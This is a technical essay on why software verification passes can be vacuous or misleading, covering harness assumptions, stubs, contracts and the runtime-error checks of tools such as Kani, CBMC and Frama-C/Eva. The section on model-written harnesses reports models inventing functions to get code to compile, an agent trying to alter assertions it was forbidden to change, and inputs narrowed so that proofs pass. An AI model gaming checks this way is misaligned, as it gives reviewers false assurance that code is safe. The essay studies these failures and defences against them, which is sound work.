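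Finding that gap requires checking for the missing input directly, for example by placing the `assert(false)` inside a condition that holds only for strings of 32 characters or more. Kani's `kani::cover` macro does this kind of check by reporting whether any execution satisfies a given condition. Kani (2023) demonstrates the macro on a function that should produce arrays in which the last element of every slice is at least the sum of the elements before it. The harness picks an arbitrary slice of a five-element array and tests the rule, and it passes. It also passes when the function's result is replaced with 5, 8, 20, 57, 70, which breaks the rule because 20 and 57 add up to more than 70.

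A cover check shows that no slice can span the whole array. The harness requires the end index to be less than the array's length, and Rust's slice notation excludes the element at the end index, so no slice includes the last element. The first attempted repair includes that element but makes empty slices impossible, as a second cover check shows. Allowing the end index to equal the length fixes both problems. Cover checks reveal such gaps only if someone thinks of the right case to check.

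These warnings are easy to miss in the output, and a script or coding assistant that reads only the final verdict will not see them. Kani's *Verification results* states that a check marked "success" may hold vacuously. Its sample report lists 786 checks with no failures, 41 of them unreachable, and one cover condition that no execution satisfied. The last line still reports that verification was successful. Kani's *Cover statement* explains that an unsatisfied cover condition does not fail the run by default, because several harnesses may share a function and the condition may be irrelevant to some of them.

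Tomb and Joshi propose a stricter coverage measure based on what the proof used. Their method labels each statement, assumption and goal. After a successful proof, the solver returns a set of labels that were enough to rule out every counterexample. Anything outside that set could change arbitrarily without making the proof fail. Their example is a binary search specified only to stay inside the array's bounds. Its `return` statements are reachable, so a line-coverage report would mark them as covered, but the proof does not depend on what they return.

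The same idea can help identify the assumptions a proof relied on. In the harness for short strings, the limit of 32 has to be among the facts the proof used, because the faulty function fails without it. The method cannot determine whether real callers stay within the limit, but it can give a reviewer a list of assumptions that need justification. The list may be longer than necessary, because solvers do not always return the smallest set. Tomb and Joshi built their version for Dafny and cite an earlier tool, VaqTree, that detects vacuous results in bounded model checking in a similar way.

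### Two thousand unit proofs in open-source projects

The best evidence on how often harnesses go wrong comes from a November 2026 study by Kolyakov and colleagues. They collected 2,005 unit proofs from 24 projects, including the virtual-machine monitor Firecracker, the FreeRTOS operating system and several encryption libraries. A unit proof is a harness together with the scope, bounds and environment model for checking one component. The median harness has seven lines.

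The overall shares with preconditions (63%), explicit loop bounds (54%) and function models (31.2%) hide a large difference between C and Rust projects:

| | C, with CBMC | Rust, with Kani |
|---|---|---|
| Unit proofs | 1,320 | 685 |
| With input preconditions | 78.7% | 32.7% |
| With explicit loop bounds | 68.9% | 25.3% |
| With function models | 44.8% | 5.0% |
| Median line coverage | 100% | 96% |

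A precondition or a low bound is not necessarily a mistake. A bound of two, the median in this study, is enough for a loop that runs once. The study did not establish how many of these preconditions and bounds exclude executions that could actually occur.

It did look for specifications that differed from what their writers evidently intended. A language model flagged candidates while it sorted the properties into categories, and one of the researchers reviewed them, confirming errors in 35 harnesses across ten projects. Of those 35, 34 still completed verification successfully. In 24 of them, the property itself was wrong. Among these, five had the missing parentheses, three used an assignment instead of a comparison, and eight saved a pointer to some data instead of the data, so a check that the function had left the data unchanged compared the data with itself. The other 11 harnesses had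 faulty conditions on which executions to check, like the `||` in x86_64.

The 35 harnesses are 1.7% of the collection, which is best read as a minimum because nobody measured how many errors the search missed. A well-formed assumption that does not hold for real callers, like the 32-character limit, would not stand out as a specification error.

When the researchers reran the collection, 1,946 of the unit proofs completed without a violation, two failed only their unwinding assertions, and none reported a broken property. This is expected in maintained projects, where developers fix a failing check or the code behind it. These results don't distinguish the 34 defective passes from the others.

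Median line coverage within the unit proofs is 98%, and 45% of those the researchers could measure reach every line. These percentages count only the lines that static analysis finds reachable from the harness, so code that no harness calls does not lower them. Coverage was below half in 124 unit proofs. Of these, 63 used fixed inputs or configurations that left other paths unexplored. In another 46, the low figure was an artefact of the measurement. Eight were vacuous because execution stopped before it reached the intended assertions.

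Kolyakov and colleagues measured coverage across 23 whole projects, counting a function as covered if any unit proof reached at least one of its lines. By this generous standard, coverage falls steeply with project size, with a rank correlation of −0.85, where −1 would mean that every larger project had lower coverage than every smaller one. The projects contain 35 to 12,570 functions, but their unit proofs reach only 1 to 264 of them. Materialize, a database with more than a million lines of code, has six unit proofs. A small library can therefore come close to full coverage, but in a large product "verified with Kani" may describe only a tiny part of the code.

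People made most of these errors, since little of the collection shows signs of AI assistance. A current language model might well notice several of them, such as the precedence error in s2n-tls, but models introduce other problems when they write harnesses.

### When a language model writes the harness

A model trying to produce code that compiles may change what the harness checks. Wang and colleagues found that after several failed attempts, models invented type definitions or function bodies to get past the Rust compiler. A proof about an invented function does not apply to the real one, so their system looks for such inventions after every attempt and sends them back for correction. The system bases its harnesses on existing tests but removes the assertions, because it is meant to find memory errors and panics. A pass therefore does not show whether the functions return the right results.

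Shanmuganathan and colleagues had an agent based on GPT-6 Luna build complete harnesses for two C projects, the data-transfer tool curl and the library libuv. The properties were the developers' own assertions, which the agent was not allowed to alter, although it sometimes tried. With these harnesses, CBMC found all three historical bugs in the test. On the corrected code, CBMC proved the property in one case and gave no answer in the other two, so a harness that exposes a bug does not always let CBMC prove that the bug is gone.

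Li and colleagues study the harder task of showing that an error cannot happen. Confirming a bug takes one execution that triggers it, but ruling one out means showing that no execution does. Their system, EVIDENT, examines the many warnings that static analysers produce for the Linux kernel, most of which are false alarms. A language model writes a harness around the suspicious code, and the sound analyser Frama-C/Eva checks whether the error is possible in that harness.

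Their main example is a real bug in an Android audio driver, which an earlier model-based filter and human reviewers had both dismissed. In simplified form, the code is:

```c
int items[16];

if (value[0] > 16)         /* value[0] is a 64-bit number from the user */
    return -EINVAL;
int n = value[0];          /* keeps only the low 32 bits */
for (int i = 1; i < n; i++)
    items[i] = value[i];
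```

A negative `value[0]` can pass the check and still make `n` larger than 16, the safe limit. For example, −(2³² − 17) is below 16, so it passes, but its low 32 bits are 17. The loop then writes to `items[16]`, one past the end.

If a model treats the check as sufficient, it may write a harness that limits `value[0]` to the normal values, 0 to 16. Eva would then correctly prove that the harness has no overflow. Having the analyser decide instead of the model does not help if the model can choose the inputs.

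EVIDENT takes that choice away. The model decides which kernel objects to build and how to connect them, but any number it supplies as an input must range over every value of its C type. The system then runs three checks on the harness:

- **Input range.** EVIDENT compares each input just after it is set with the same input when execution enters the driver code. This catches a harness that starts with the full range and then returns early if an index is too large.
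- **Reaching the reported operation.** In one harness, the model built an object with the wrong layout. Eva found an invalid memory access before the suspicious line and stopped following that path, so the absence of an alarm at that line meant nothing.
- **Reaching the steps before it.** The original warning lists the places through which the dangerous value travels. If Eva reaches a later place but not an earlier one, the harness has probably bypassed part of the route, as the null callback did.

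If a check fails, the model gets the result and tries again. EVIDENT dismisses a warning only if the harness passes all three checks and Eva rules out the error. Otherwise a person still has to look at the warning.

Li and colleagues tested this on 200 warnings from Android drivers, of which 40 were confirmed bugs and 160 were false alarms. They compared EVIDENT with BugLens, a system in which a language model judges the warnings, and with the coding agent Codex, which could search the kernel source. The table also includes three weakened versions of EVIDENT. All results are for GPT-5.5:

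| Method | False alarms dismissed (of 160) | Real bugs dismissed (of 40) |
|---|---|---|
| BugLens | 127 | 14 |
| Codex | 124 | 18 |
| Codex, told to avoid missing bugs | 123 | 11 |
| EVIDENT | 102 | 0 |
| EVIDENT, model chooses inputs, no harness checks | 116 | 9 |
| EVIDENT, full input ranges, no harness checks | 99 | 1 |
| EVIDENT, model makes the final decision | 98 | 4 |

The input restriction accounts for most of the difference. In eight of the nine bugs lost without it, the model had given an input too narrow a range. The harness checks recovered the ninth. When GPT-5.5 was given Eva's results and made the final decision itself, it dismissed four real bugs, three of them because it reasoned incorrectly about C integers. With three other models, EVIDENT also dismissed no real bugs, but it removed fewer false alarms, between 78 and 98.

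EVIDENT makes more work for reviewers. With GPT-5.5, it left 58 false alarms standing, against 33 for BugLens, and its overall accuracy was lower, at 71.0% against 76.5%. In nine cases, the false alarm arose because the harness had skipped a check in a caller, which is the harmless kind of unfaithfulness. Accuracy counts a dismissed bug and an unnecessary review equally, but the dismissed bug matters more to someone who wants to know whether code is safe.

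Missing none of the 40 bugs is encouraging but limited evidence. The bugs are not independent, since 39 come from a single detector and two groups of drivers. Even if they were, a method that misses 7% of bugs would have about a one-in-twenty chance of missing none of the 40. Li and colleagues also developed the harness checks on the same 200 warnings, though they used harnesses from a different model and finalized the checks before the evaluation. The baseline results may soon be out of date, because GPT-5.5 dates from April 2026 and newer models may judge warnings better.

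EVIDENT's checks do not prove that a harness is faithful, as Li and colleagues state. The checks look for specific construction errors and assume that the model is attempting the task rather than trying to evade them. The range check examines each input separately, so it could miss a harness that returns early whenever two inputs differ. Each input could keep its full range even though the analysis past that return never covers unequal pairs. The route check confirms that Eva can reach each listed place, but not that a single execution passes through them in order with the dangerous value. To prove that a harness preserves every relevant execution, Eva would have to analyse the original program with the same precision. That is impractical for a kernel, which is why the harness was needed.

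## What follows when callers, libraries and hardware are only assumed to behave?

The harnesses so far gave `copy_name` its buffer directly. In a larger program, the buffer would often come from another function:

```c
void store_name(const char *src)
{
    char *dst = get_buffer();
    copy_name(dst, src);
}
```

Suppose `get_buffer` belongs to a library whose source is not part of the check. The real function returns a pointer to 32 bytes. Whoever sets up the check writes a stub, a simplified replacement, and gets the size wrong:

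```c
char *get_buffer(void)
{
    static char name[64];
    return name;
}
```

With this stub, the faulty `copy_name` passes because its last write goes no further than `dst[32]`, which is within 64 bytes. In the shipped program, the same write lands one byte past the end of the buffer. The unwinding assertions hold, the harness admits strings of up to 39 characters, and every line is reachable, so neither a probe nor a coverage report reveals the problem.

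### Models that allow too much or too little

Like a harness, an environment model can cause false alarms by adding behaviour that the real environment lacks, and can hide errors by leaving out behaviour that it has. The 64-byte stub has both faults, since it allows a buffer that never occurs and leaves out the only one that does.

Working through three stubs by hand, with strings of up to 39 characters, gives these results:

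| Buffer that the stub returns | Faulty `copy_name` | Repaired `copy_name` |
|---|---|---|
| 64 bytes | Passes (bug hidden) | Passes |
| 32 bytes | Fails | Passes |
| Any size from 1 to 64 bytes | Fails | Fails (false alarm) |

The variable-size stub's possible sizes include the real one, so the stub cannot hide the bug, but it makes the repaired function fail too, for instance on a 16-byte buffer. A programmer who sees that false alarm will want to exclude small buffers, and the limit has to be exactly right. The repaired function needs 32 bytes and the faulty one needs 33, so assuming "at least 33 bytes" would make the faulty function pass.

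A difference of one also matters in an example from *AutoSOUP* (Amusuo, Le Lievre and colleagues, 2026). A loop fills a ten-element array and runs one step too far if another function returns 10. A stub for that function hides the error if it can return only values below 10, but exposes it if it can also return 10.

AutoSOUP combines program analysis with a language model to write unit proofs for embedded operating systems written in C. It starts with permissive models, under which about 413 of 580 checks passed per unit proof on average. After it added preconditions and tightened the models, 532 of 539 passed. AutoSOUP did not repair any code, so the improvement came mainly from assumptions. Those assumptions may all be correct, but a reader who sees only the final results cannot tell whether they are.

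Models often get these assumptions wrong when they don't have to justify each one. Amusuo and colleagues asked the coding agent Codex to write unit proofs for code containing 60 known vulnerabilities. The proofs missed 43 vulnerabilities, 14 of them because Codex had modeled the code's environment inaccurately. AutoSOUP missed two for the same reason when it checked one source file at a time.

Automatically generated stubs can also leave out real behaviour. According to CProver's *Automatically Generating Properties*, the default stub from CBMC's companion tool goto-instrument only returns an arbitrary value. This covers everything the real function could return but omits its side effects. Suppose a program sets `n` to 0 and calls `read_length(&n)`, which should store a message length in `n`. With the default stub, `n` stays 0 and the check covers only empty messages. A `havoc` option gives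 arbitrary values to the variables that a function might change, but it does not follow the pointers in a linked list or fill arrays of unknown size.

### Each assumption becomes an obligation

Assume-guarantee reasoning is a way to track assumptions between functions. A contract for `get_buffer` might state that the returned pointer addresses at least 32 bytes. The check of `store_name` may then assume this, but somebody has to prove that the real `get_buffer` satisfies it. Similarly, the check of `copy_name` may assume a 32-byte destination and a terminated source string, which every caller then has to provide. CBMC's *Requires and Ensures Clauses* describes preconditions as obligations on the caller.

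When a contract replaces a call, CBMC, like ESBMC, asserts the precondition and assumes the postcondition. CBMC's *Replacing a Function by a Contract* leaves it to the user to prove that the real function satisfies the contract. CBMC's *Function Contracts* shows the safe order, which is to prove the function against its contract before using the contract in place of calls. These steps are separate commands, so the caller's check can succeed even if nobody has checked the function.

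A stub can also hide errors inside the function it replaces. Polyspace Code Prover, a commercial static analyser, ignores the body of a stubbed function even if the source is available. MathWorks' *Code Prover Assumptions About Stubbed Functions* states that the tool does not check the body for runtime errors.

Sun and colleagues set out when a result obtained with stubs applies to the program with its real functions:

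- Every call meets the precondition of the function it calls.
- Every stubbed function satisfies its contract and passes its own safety checks.
- The stubs cover every effect of the real functions, including changes to memory.
- The checks of the stubbed functions cover all the executions that their callers can trigger, and the bounded formulas represent the code faithfully.

For `store_name`, these obligations can expose the bug that the 64-byte stub hid. If the contract requires `get_buffer` to provide 64 bytes, or even the 33 that the faulty copy needs, the real `get_buffer` fails its contract check.

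The requirement about effects is easy to overlook because a contract's list of permitted changes also rules out any change not listed. ESBMC's *Function Contracts and Modular Verification* calls this list the frame condition. If `get_buffer` resets a global counter and the contract omits this, the caller's proof still uses the counter's old value.

The chain of obligations ends where there is no more code to check, for example at a closed library, the language runtime or a hardware device. The proof's assumptions about these components remain assumptions unless someone justifies them another way.

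### Starting from the assumptions that make code safe

Accurate models take a lot of work, and permissive ones raise many false alarms. Das, Lahiri and colleagues, in *Angelic Verification*, respond by reversing the usual treatment of unknowns. They call an ordinary verifier "demonic" because it reports an error if any possible value of an unknown causes one. An "angelic" verifier asks a weaker question about a program P:

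$$\exists\, \varphi \in \Phi:\ \varphi \models P$$

Here Φ is a set of acceptable specifications for the unknowns, and φ ⊨ P means that no assertion in P can fail if φ holds. The verifier issues a warning only if it finds no acceptable φ.

An acceptable specification must be concise and must not exclude states the user expects to occur. In one example, a procedure tests whether a pointer is null, handles both cases, and then uses the pointer either way. Assuming that the pointer is never null would prevent a null-pointer failure but make the null branch unreachable, so the tool rejects the assumption and issues a warning. Another procedure uses the result of a library call without testing it. Here the tool assumes that the library never returns null and gives no warning.

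Das and colleagues designed this approach to rank warnings, and it is reasonable for that purpose. *Angelic Checking within Static Driver Verifier* (Lahiri, Lal and colleagues, 2020) later applied it to Microsoft's checker for Windows drivers. But the absence of a warning is evidence of safety only once someone has shown that the assumptions behind it hold. For the library call, this means showing that it never returns null, even when memory runs out.

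An angelic checker that could express string lengths might miss the bug in `copy_name` by assuming that `src` has fewer than 32 characters. Every line of the function would remain reachable under that assumption, so the checker would accept it and give no warning. Das and colleagues let users list states that no specification may exclude, such as values observed in a running program. A user who had recorded a 35-character name could block the assumption by listing that name.

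### How BMC-Agent tests an assumption against callers

BMC-Agent also looks for conditions under which a function is safe, but compares them with what the function's callers do. Its `read_u32` example, the helper that reads four bytes without a length check, comes from VibeOS. Sun and colleagues wrote the packet parser around the helper themselves to illustrate the method. The developer's post, *VibeOS, an aarch64 Operating System built completely in Claude Code*, describes a system that boots on a Raspberry Pi, browses the web and runs DOOM.

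The parser takes a buffer and its length, `len`. It rejects packets shorter than 8 bytes and uses `read_u32` to read a count, c, from bytes 4 to 7. It then rejects the packet unless 8 + 4c ≤ `len`. If the packet passes, the parser reads c numbers of four bytes each, starting at byte 8. The last of these ends at byte 7 + 4c, which is less than `len`. Every call to `read_u32` therefore has the four readable bytes it needs, provided the buffer really contains `len` bytes.

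The parser does this calculation in 64 bits. In 32 bits, a count of 2³⁰ would make 4c wrap around to 0, so the packet would pass the length check and the parser would read far past the end. A solver should check the precondition because a caller can appear to guarantee it without doing so.

BMC-Agent infers contracts for called functions before it infers contracts for their callers. A language model drafts each contract from the function's body and a limited number of call sites. The body shows what its operations require. The call sites reveal the arguments that real callers supply, any tests they make first and what they do with the returned value. If the body and the calls suggest conflicting conditions, the model can look up more call sites and revise the draft.

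The bounded model checker then checks each function against its contract. A counterexample may come from an actual bug or from a missing precondition, so BMC-Agent examines it in four stages:

1. **Callee feasibility.** BMC-Agent replaces the stubs with the real functions, keeps the inputs from the counterexample and runs the checker again. This removes failures that depend on a return value the real function never produces.
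2. **Input reachability.** Working up from caller to caller, the solver looks for a way to pass the inputs in question. It treats each step separately, so a chain of possible steps does not prove that one execution can take them all.
3. **Dynamic replay.** A language model writes a program that starts from the highest caller in the chain, and BMC-Agent compiles and runs it. A crash counts only if it occurs during or after the call to the function under check.
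4. **Realism audit.** Fixed rules and then a language model assess whether the failure could arise in the deployed system. It might, for example, depend on a hardware state that cannot occur.

For `read_u32`, the counterexample is a non-null pointer with fewer than four readable bytes. The function calls no other functions, so replacing stubs makes no difference. The parser never passes such a pointer, so the counterexample fails the reachability check and BMC-Agent looks for a missing precondition.

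On 600 functions from VibeOS, the checker produced 3,670 counterexamples, which BMC-Agent merged into 785 groups. Of these, 161 reached the realism audit and 43 became reports. Sun and colleagues read the source and confirmed 21 of the reports, mostly arithmetic and memory errors. Most failures found by checking functions in isolation were therefore not confirmed as bugs in the system. The figures do not show how many real bugs these stages discarded, because there was no complete list of VibeOS's bugs to compare with. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the replay controls only part of the system's state and may miss bugs that appear on the real platform.

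### When may a tool strengthen a precondition?

When BMC-Agent dismisses a counterexample, it can add a condition to the contract so that the same failure does not recur. This could hide a real bug, because the model checker cannot determine from the function alone whether callers already meet the condition or it merely removes the failure.

Sun and colleagues therefore define when a new condition is admissible. Suppose the checker finds that the faulty `copy_name` fails on a 35-character string, and the model proposes the precondition that `src` has fewer than 32 characters. The definition has four parts:

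- **Effective.** The new condition excludes the counterexample. This one does, since 35 is not less than 32.
- **Satisfiable.** It still allows some input. Short strings remain.
- **Non-deleting.** If it removes any other counterexample, validation must have found that one spurious too. Here the condition also removes strings of 32, 33 and 34 characters, among others, and each of these needs its own verdict.
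- **Justified.** No observed caller can pass an input that the condition excludes. If one caller copies names from a file without limiting their length, the proposal fails.

The new condition excludes the counterexample by construction. BMC-Agent can test satisfiability with an `assert(false)` probe, and it tests justification by checking the condition at the observed call sites with the solver. It does not enforce non-deletion, because that would require every possible counterexample and the checker reports only some.

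Sun and colleagues prove that a justified condition keeps every counterexample that an observed caller and the real called functions can produce. The failures that can disappear without review are those that no observed caller triggers, though an outside caller might still trigger them. The proof assumes that justification holds exactly, whereas the solver checks it only within the model and bounds of its queries.

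During the VibeOS run, BMC-Agent rejected 95 proposed conditions in 611 rounds of refinement. A tool that accepted every condition sufficient to make the check pass would have kept them.

AutoSOUP compares preconditions with callers in a similar way, but it uses a language model instead of a solver to decide whether a caller guarantees the condition. Amusuo and colleagues also warn that their static analysis may miss calls made through function pointers. A condition can then appear to hold for every caller even though a missed caller violates it.

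### Callers outside the code

Both `read_u32` and `parse_packet` are public, so code outside the project can call them. An external caller could pass `read_u32` a two-byte buffer, or pass `parse_packet` a length greater than the buffer's size. Either call can read past the end of the buffer, even though every caller inside the project is safe.

A caller can violate the precondition without being hostile. The code available to a model adding a feature next month may show only that `read_u32` takes a pointer, not that it needs four bytes. The earlier proof does not cover the new call until someone checks the precondition there. Giving `read_u32` a length parameter would let it reject short buffers itself, but C provides no general way to confirm that the length is correct, so the caller would still be responsible for passing the right one.

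Amusuo and colleagues found a public function with this problem in RIOT, an operating system for small devices. AutoSOUP inferred that a memory copy in RIOT's messaging code would be safe if an input string stayed below a certain length. It then traced the string back to the public function `nanocoap_sock_post`. Because that function did not check the length, AutoSOUP reported a possible overflow rather than treating the limit as a precondition.

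A missing check is not always a defect. In *When is LLM-Based Program Reasoning Correct?*, Liu, Li and colleagues discuss an AI-generated bug report about `storebuffer`, a helper function in the data-transfer tool curl. The function writes one character and advances a pointer without checking for space. The curl developers rejected the report because callers are responsible for making sure there is room. Their position is easier to defend because `storebuffer` is declared `static`. Code in other source files cannot call it by name, so a reviewer can find all the direct calls in one file. If the function were public, the reviewer could not list all its future callers.

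### Threads, timers and devices

Some behaviour goes unchecked because the tool does not model it. AutoSOUP excludes programs in which threads share memory and may interfere, since standard bounded model checkers assume that instructions run in a single sequence. Amusuo and colleagues also report that CBMC missed two known vulnerabilities even though AutoSOUP had set up the check. One depended on how a timer behaves, and the other was a memory leak involving a custom function for freeing memory, which CBMC did not support.

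Device state can change between two reads. C programmers mark variables that hold such state `volatile`, but CBMC treats them like any other variable by default, according to Ubuntu's *goto-instrument* manual page. The page describes a function that reads a temperature sensor in kelvin, returns an error if the value is above 1,273, and otherwise reads the sensor again to convert it to Celsius. If the first reading is 1,200 and the second is 2,000, the function returns 1,727 degrees, although its limit is 1,000. CBMC reports success by default because it treats both readings as the same. With an option that lets each reading take any value, it finds the error.

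A clock model that returns arbitrary readings is too permissive, because it lets time run backwards. An example on the same manual page uses a clock that starts at zero and advances by 0 to 100 at each reading, and with this model the check that message timestamps never decrease passes. But a real 32-bit clock eventually wraps around to zero, so a message sent just before the wraparound gets a larger timestamp than the next message. The proof does not cover this case, because the model's two readings never get near the wraparound.

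### Claims about a set of possible programs

Liu and colleagues propose a general way to state what such results mean. They treat a piece of code f as standing for many complete programs, each of which adds the missing functions, types and surroundings. A completion model M(f) is the set of these programs that count as admissible. A claim that f has a bug then means that the bug occurs in at least one admissible program, while a claim that f is safe means that every admissible program is safe:

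$$\exists\, C \in M(f):\ C \models \mathit{Bug} \qquad\qquad \forall\, C \in M(f):\ C \models \mathit{Safe}$$

Two people can therefore disagree about a bug without either reasoning incorrectly. One rejected report to curl described memory corruption that occurs if two threads use the same list of cookies. The developers replied that curl never runs the affected function concurrently. Another report described an overflow that requires a time value larger than 64 bits can hold. The developers dismissed it for that reason, although the C standard does not strictly rule out such a value.

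Liu and colleagues took 12 bug reports that curl's developers had rejected and asked GPT-5.4 to build a program around the code in which the reported bug occurs. When the researchers accepted any program that compiled, the model succeeded for ten reports. When the program also had to fit the model's predictions of how the missing code would behave, it succeeded for four. After the researchers added facts about curl to the prompt, such as that the code runs in a single thread, it succeeded for none. They chose those facts to match the developers' reasons for rejecting the reports, so the last result illustrates the idea more than it tests it.

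Shrinking the set of admissible programs makes a bug harder to demonstrate and safety easier to prove. If the set is empty, every safety claim is true, which is another kind of vacuous result. The pass for `store_name` with the 64-byte stub is correct for programs where `get_buffer` returns 64 bytes, but in the shipped program it does not.

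## What does the absence of runtime errors leave unsaid?

Suppose the loop bound in the check of `copy_name` excludes no executions, the harness allows every string that real callers pass, and the stubs match the functions they replace. A pass then applies to the shipped program, but it establishes only the property that the tool checked. Without a written specification, that property is usually the absence of runtime errors.

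A runtime error is an execution fault such as an out-of-bounds access, an integer overflow, a division by zero or a panic (Rust's term for an abrupt stop after an error). The programming language defines these faults, regardless of the program's purpose. A program is free of runtime errors if no permitted execution contains one. *Silver Level*, a guide from AdaCore, the company behind the SPARK tools, describes this goal for Ada as a program that never raises an unexpected exception. Delmas and colleagues list the absence of panics separately from algorithmic correctness and conformance to a protocol.

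### Each tool has its own list

Tools differ in which faults they look for, and some checks need a flag. This table draws on Debian's *CBMC(1)*, Kani's *Soundness* and ESBMC's *Documentation*:

| Tool | On by default | Only on request |
|---|---|---|
| CBMC, from 6.0 | Array bounds, pointers, signed overflow, division by zero, invalid shifts | Memory leaks, unsigned overflow, overflow in pointer arithmetic, lossy conversions, floating-point overflow |
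| Kani | Array bounds, pointers, integer overflow, division by zero, invalid shifts, panics, memory leaks | Uninitialised memory, invalid values (such as a Boolean that is neither 0 nor 1) |
| ESBMC | Array bounds, pointers, division by zero | Data races, deadlocks |

Recent studies used CBMC 6.10.0, Kani 0.67.0 and ESBMC 8.3.0. ESBMC's documentation is inconsistent about whether the tool checks for memory leaks and integer overflow by default. The overview lists both as defaults, but *Memory Model and Pointer Safety* describes leak detection as opt-in, and the README's default list, which appears in a passage on concurrent programs, omits both. It is therefore safer to request these checks explicitly when they are needed.

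Some faults are on neither list. Kani does not detect data races, and it does not enforce Rust's rules on when two pointers may refer to the same memory. Kani can detect a violation of those rules only if the violation leads to another failure that Kani checks for.

CBMC's check for unsigned overflow is optional because C defines the result, which is that the number wraps around to zero. If the packet parser in the previous section calculated its lengths in 32 bits, the default checks would still find the bug, since the wrapped length leads to a read past the end of the buffer. But an invoice total that wrapped would pass the default checks if it were only used as a total, because the program would break no rule of C.

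An agent may also choose the list of checks separately for each function. In BMC-Agent, a language model selects optional checks for their relevance to the code, because Sun and colleagues found that enabling every check for every function would make real violations hard to find among irrelevant reports. Two functions can therefore both be "verified clean" after passing different checks.

### A write into the next field

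A check can also be coarser than its name suggests. CBMC's pointer check requires a write to stay inside its object, and if a buffer is one field of a larger record, the object is the whole record:

```c
struct account {
    char name[32];
    char locked;        /* 1 if the account is locked */
};
```

Suppose a program calls the faulty `copy_name` with `a.name` as the destination and a name of 32 characters. The terminator lands at offset 32, which is the `locked` field, so the write sets `locked` to 0 and unlocks the account. The pointer check still passes because offset 32 is inside the 33-byte record.

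CBMC's separate array-bounds check does not help here, because inside `copy_name` the destination is a pointer with no array size attached. ESBMC's memory model uses the same whole-object rule. The Frama-C bug report *Failure to detect overflows into an allocated area within a struct* described a similar gap in E-ACSL, a Frama-C tool that checks conditions while a program runs. E-ACSL treated a record with two eight-byte buffers as a single block, so it missed a write to `n.buf1[12]` that landed in the second buffer.

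An assertion in the harness that `locked` keeps its value would expose the bug. But someone has to think to write that assertion, and it is already a small piece of specification.

### One interval, worked by hand

The sets of possible values that Eva computes often take the form of intervals. Suppose a sensor delivers a reading `adc` between 0 and 1,023 and the program multiplies it by 100. The result lies in

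$$[0,\,1023] \times 100 = [0,\,102300]$$

The largest signed 16-bit integer is 32,767, so on a 16-bit processor the interval extends past that limit and Eva raises an alarm. On a 32-bit processor, where the limit is about 2.1 billion, it raises none. *ESBMC-Arduino* (2026), a study of software for open-hardware industrial controllers, reports these verdicts for both Frama-C/Eva 32.1 and CBMC 6.10.0. The bug is real, since a reading of 328 is enough to cause the overflow.

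Other alarms do not. Consider these lines on a 32-bit processor:

```c
int rest  = 1023 - adc;
int total = adc + rest;
int share = 5000 / total;
```

The interval for `rest` is [0, 1023]. Adding the intervals for `adc` and `rest` gives [0, 2046] for `total`. That interval contains zero, so an analysis based only on intervals warns of a division by zero. But `total` is always 1023 because `rest` equals 1023 minus `adc`, a relationship that the two intervals do not record.

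Let R be the values that a variable can really take, A the set that the analyser computes, and E the values that cause an error. A sound analyser guarantees that A contains all of R, which gives

$$R \subseteq A \;\wedge\; A \cap E = \varnothing \;\Rightarrow\; R \cap E = \varnothing$$

If the computed set contains no bad value, neither does the real one, however long the program runs. This is why EVIDENT could dismiss a warning when Eva raised no alarm. An alarm does not by itself prove that the program has an error, because the computed set can contain bad values that the real one does not. In the example, R contains only 1,023, while A runs from 0 to 2,046 and overlaps E at zero.

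Debian's *GOTO-ANALYZER(1)* explains that CBMC, a bounded model checker, considers too few behaviours because it leaves out executions beyond the bound, while an abstract interpreter such as goto-analyzer considers too many. A counterexample from CBMC is therefore stronger evidence of an error than an alarm from goto-analyzer, provided that the harness admits only realistic inputs. *ESBMC-Arduino* describes a case where it did not, in a program that subtracts 5 from a 16-bit sensor reading. Both CBMC and ESBMC reported an overflow for a reading of −32,764, which the sensor cannot produce. CBMC's false alarm disappeared only after the researchers manually limited the reading to the range 0 to 1,023.

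### A copy that copies nothing

A flawless check for runtime errors would accept this replacement for `copy_name`:

```c
void copy_name(char *dst, const char *src)
{
    dst[0] = '\0';
}
```

The function writes a single byte, which fits in any buffer the program passes. It has no loop, so the verification result covers source strings of every length. A program that used it would store every name as the empty string, so any two users would appear to have the same name.

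Stating more of the function's purpose excludes more wrong versions. With a 32-byte destination and a source string of n characters, all four versions in this table are free of runtime errors:

| Version | `dst` contains a terminator | Its text is a prefix of `src` | Its length is the smaller of n and 31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the empty string | Yes | Yes | No |
| Stops at 30 characters | Yes | Yes | No |
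| Writes an `x` for each character, up to 31 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Repaired loop | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A function that copies nothing would satisfy the first two properties. It satisfies the second because the empty string is a prefix of every string. Someone who proved both properties could reasonably, but wrongly, believe that they had specified a copy.

### Narrow proofs without a bound, and functional proofs with one

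Raising or removing a loop bound makes a check cover more executions without changing the property being checked. *Verifying Linux's Rust Code* (Klaus, 2026) gives an example from Binder, which Android apps use to communicate with system services. Binder's deserializer, which turns raw bytes from apps into objects, is part of the Linux kernel, so a panic there could crash the device.

Binder's maintainer named two properties worth proving. The code must not panic on any input, and when it cleans up objects, the cleanup must exactly match what it translated earlier. Klaus's team translated the deserializer into Lean and proved the first property, showing that the function returns either a valid object or an error code for every possible sequence of input bytes. The theorem holds for any number of loop iterations, but a deserializer that rejected every message with an error code would also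 satisfy it. The cleanup property is still unproved.

The theorem also has conditions. The translation tools could not handle one of the original data types, so the team replaced it with an array of 40 bytes and added compile-time checks that the layout matches the kernel's. The proof assumes one unproved fact about the sizes of types.

Runtime Verification, the company where Klaus works, has proved another property of this kind for a Rust rewrite of a Linux parser. On every input, the parser avoids undefined behaviour, meaning an operation for which the language guarantees nothing. This rules out the memory errors that attackers exploit, but it still allows the parser to fail in a controlled way or run forever instead of returning normally.

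A proof can also check functional behavior, but only within a small bound. For *A Tale of Two Case Studies* (2025), Tafese, Gurfinkel and colleagues wrote 83 unit proofs of functional properties for four Rust data-structure libraries and ran them with two bounded model checkers, Kani and SeaBMC. One proof creates a list with room for four elements, adds up to four arbitrary values and checks that each addition increases the length by one. If the list is full, the proof adds another value and checks that the library panics. The proof covers only lists of this capacity, but it would catch a function that added nothing.

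Here the panic is part of the correct behaviour. A version that silently discarded the fifth value would have no runtime errors, but it would be wrong. SeaBMC also has a mode in which a panic ends the execution without counting as an error. A pass in that mode can establish functional properties of the executions that don't panic, but it does not show that panics are impossible.

### The case for checking runtime errors anyway

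The main advantage of checking only for runtime errors is that the specification already exists. CBMC's documentation includes a program that tests `x + y <= INT_MAX` before adding x and y, in order to prevent an overflow. The test performs the same addition, so it can overflow too, and CBMC reports the error without any information about the program's purpose. This suits generated code, which rarely comes with a specification of its own.

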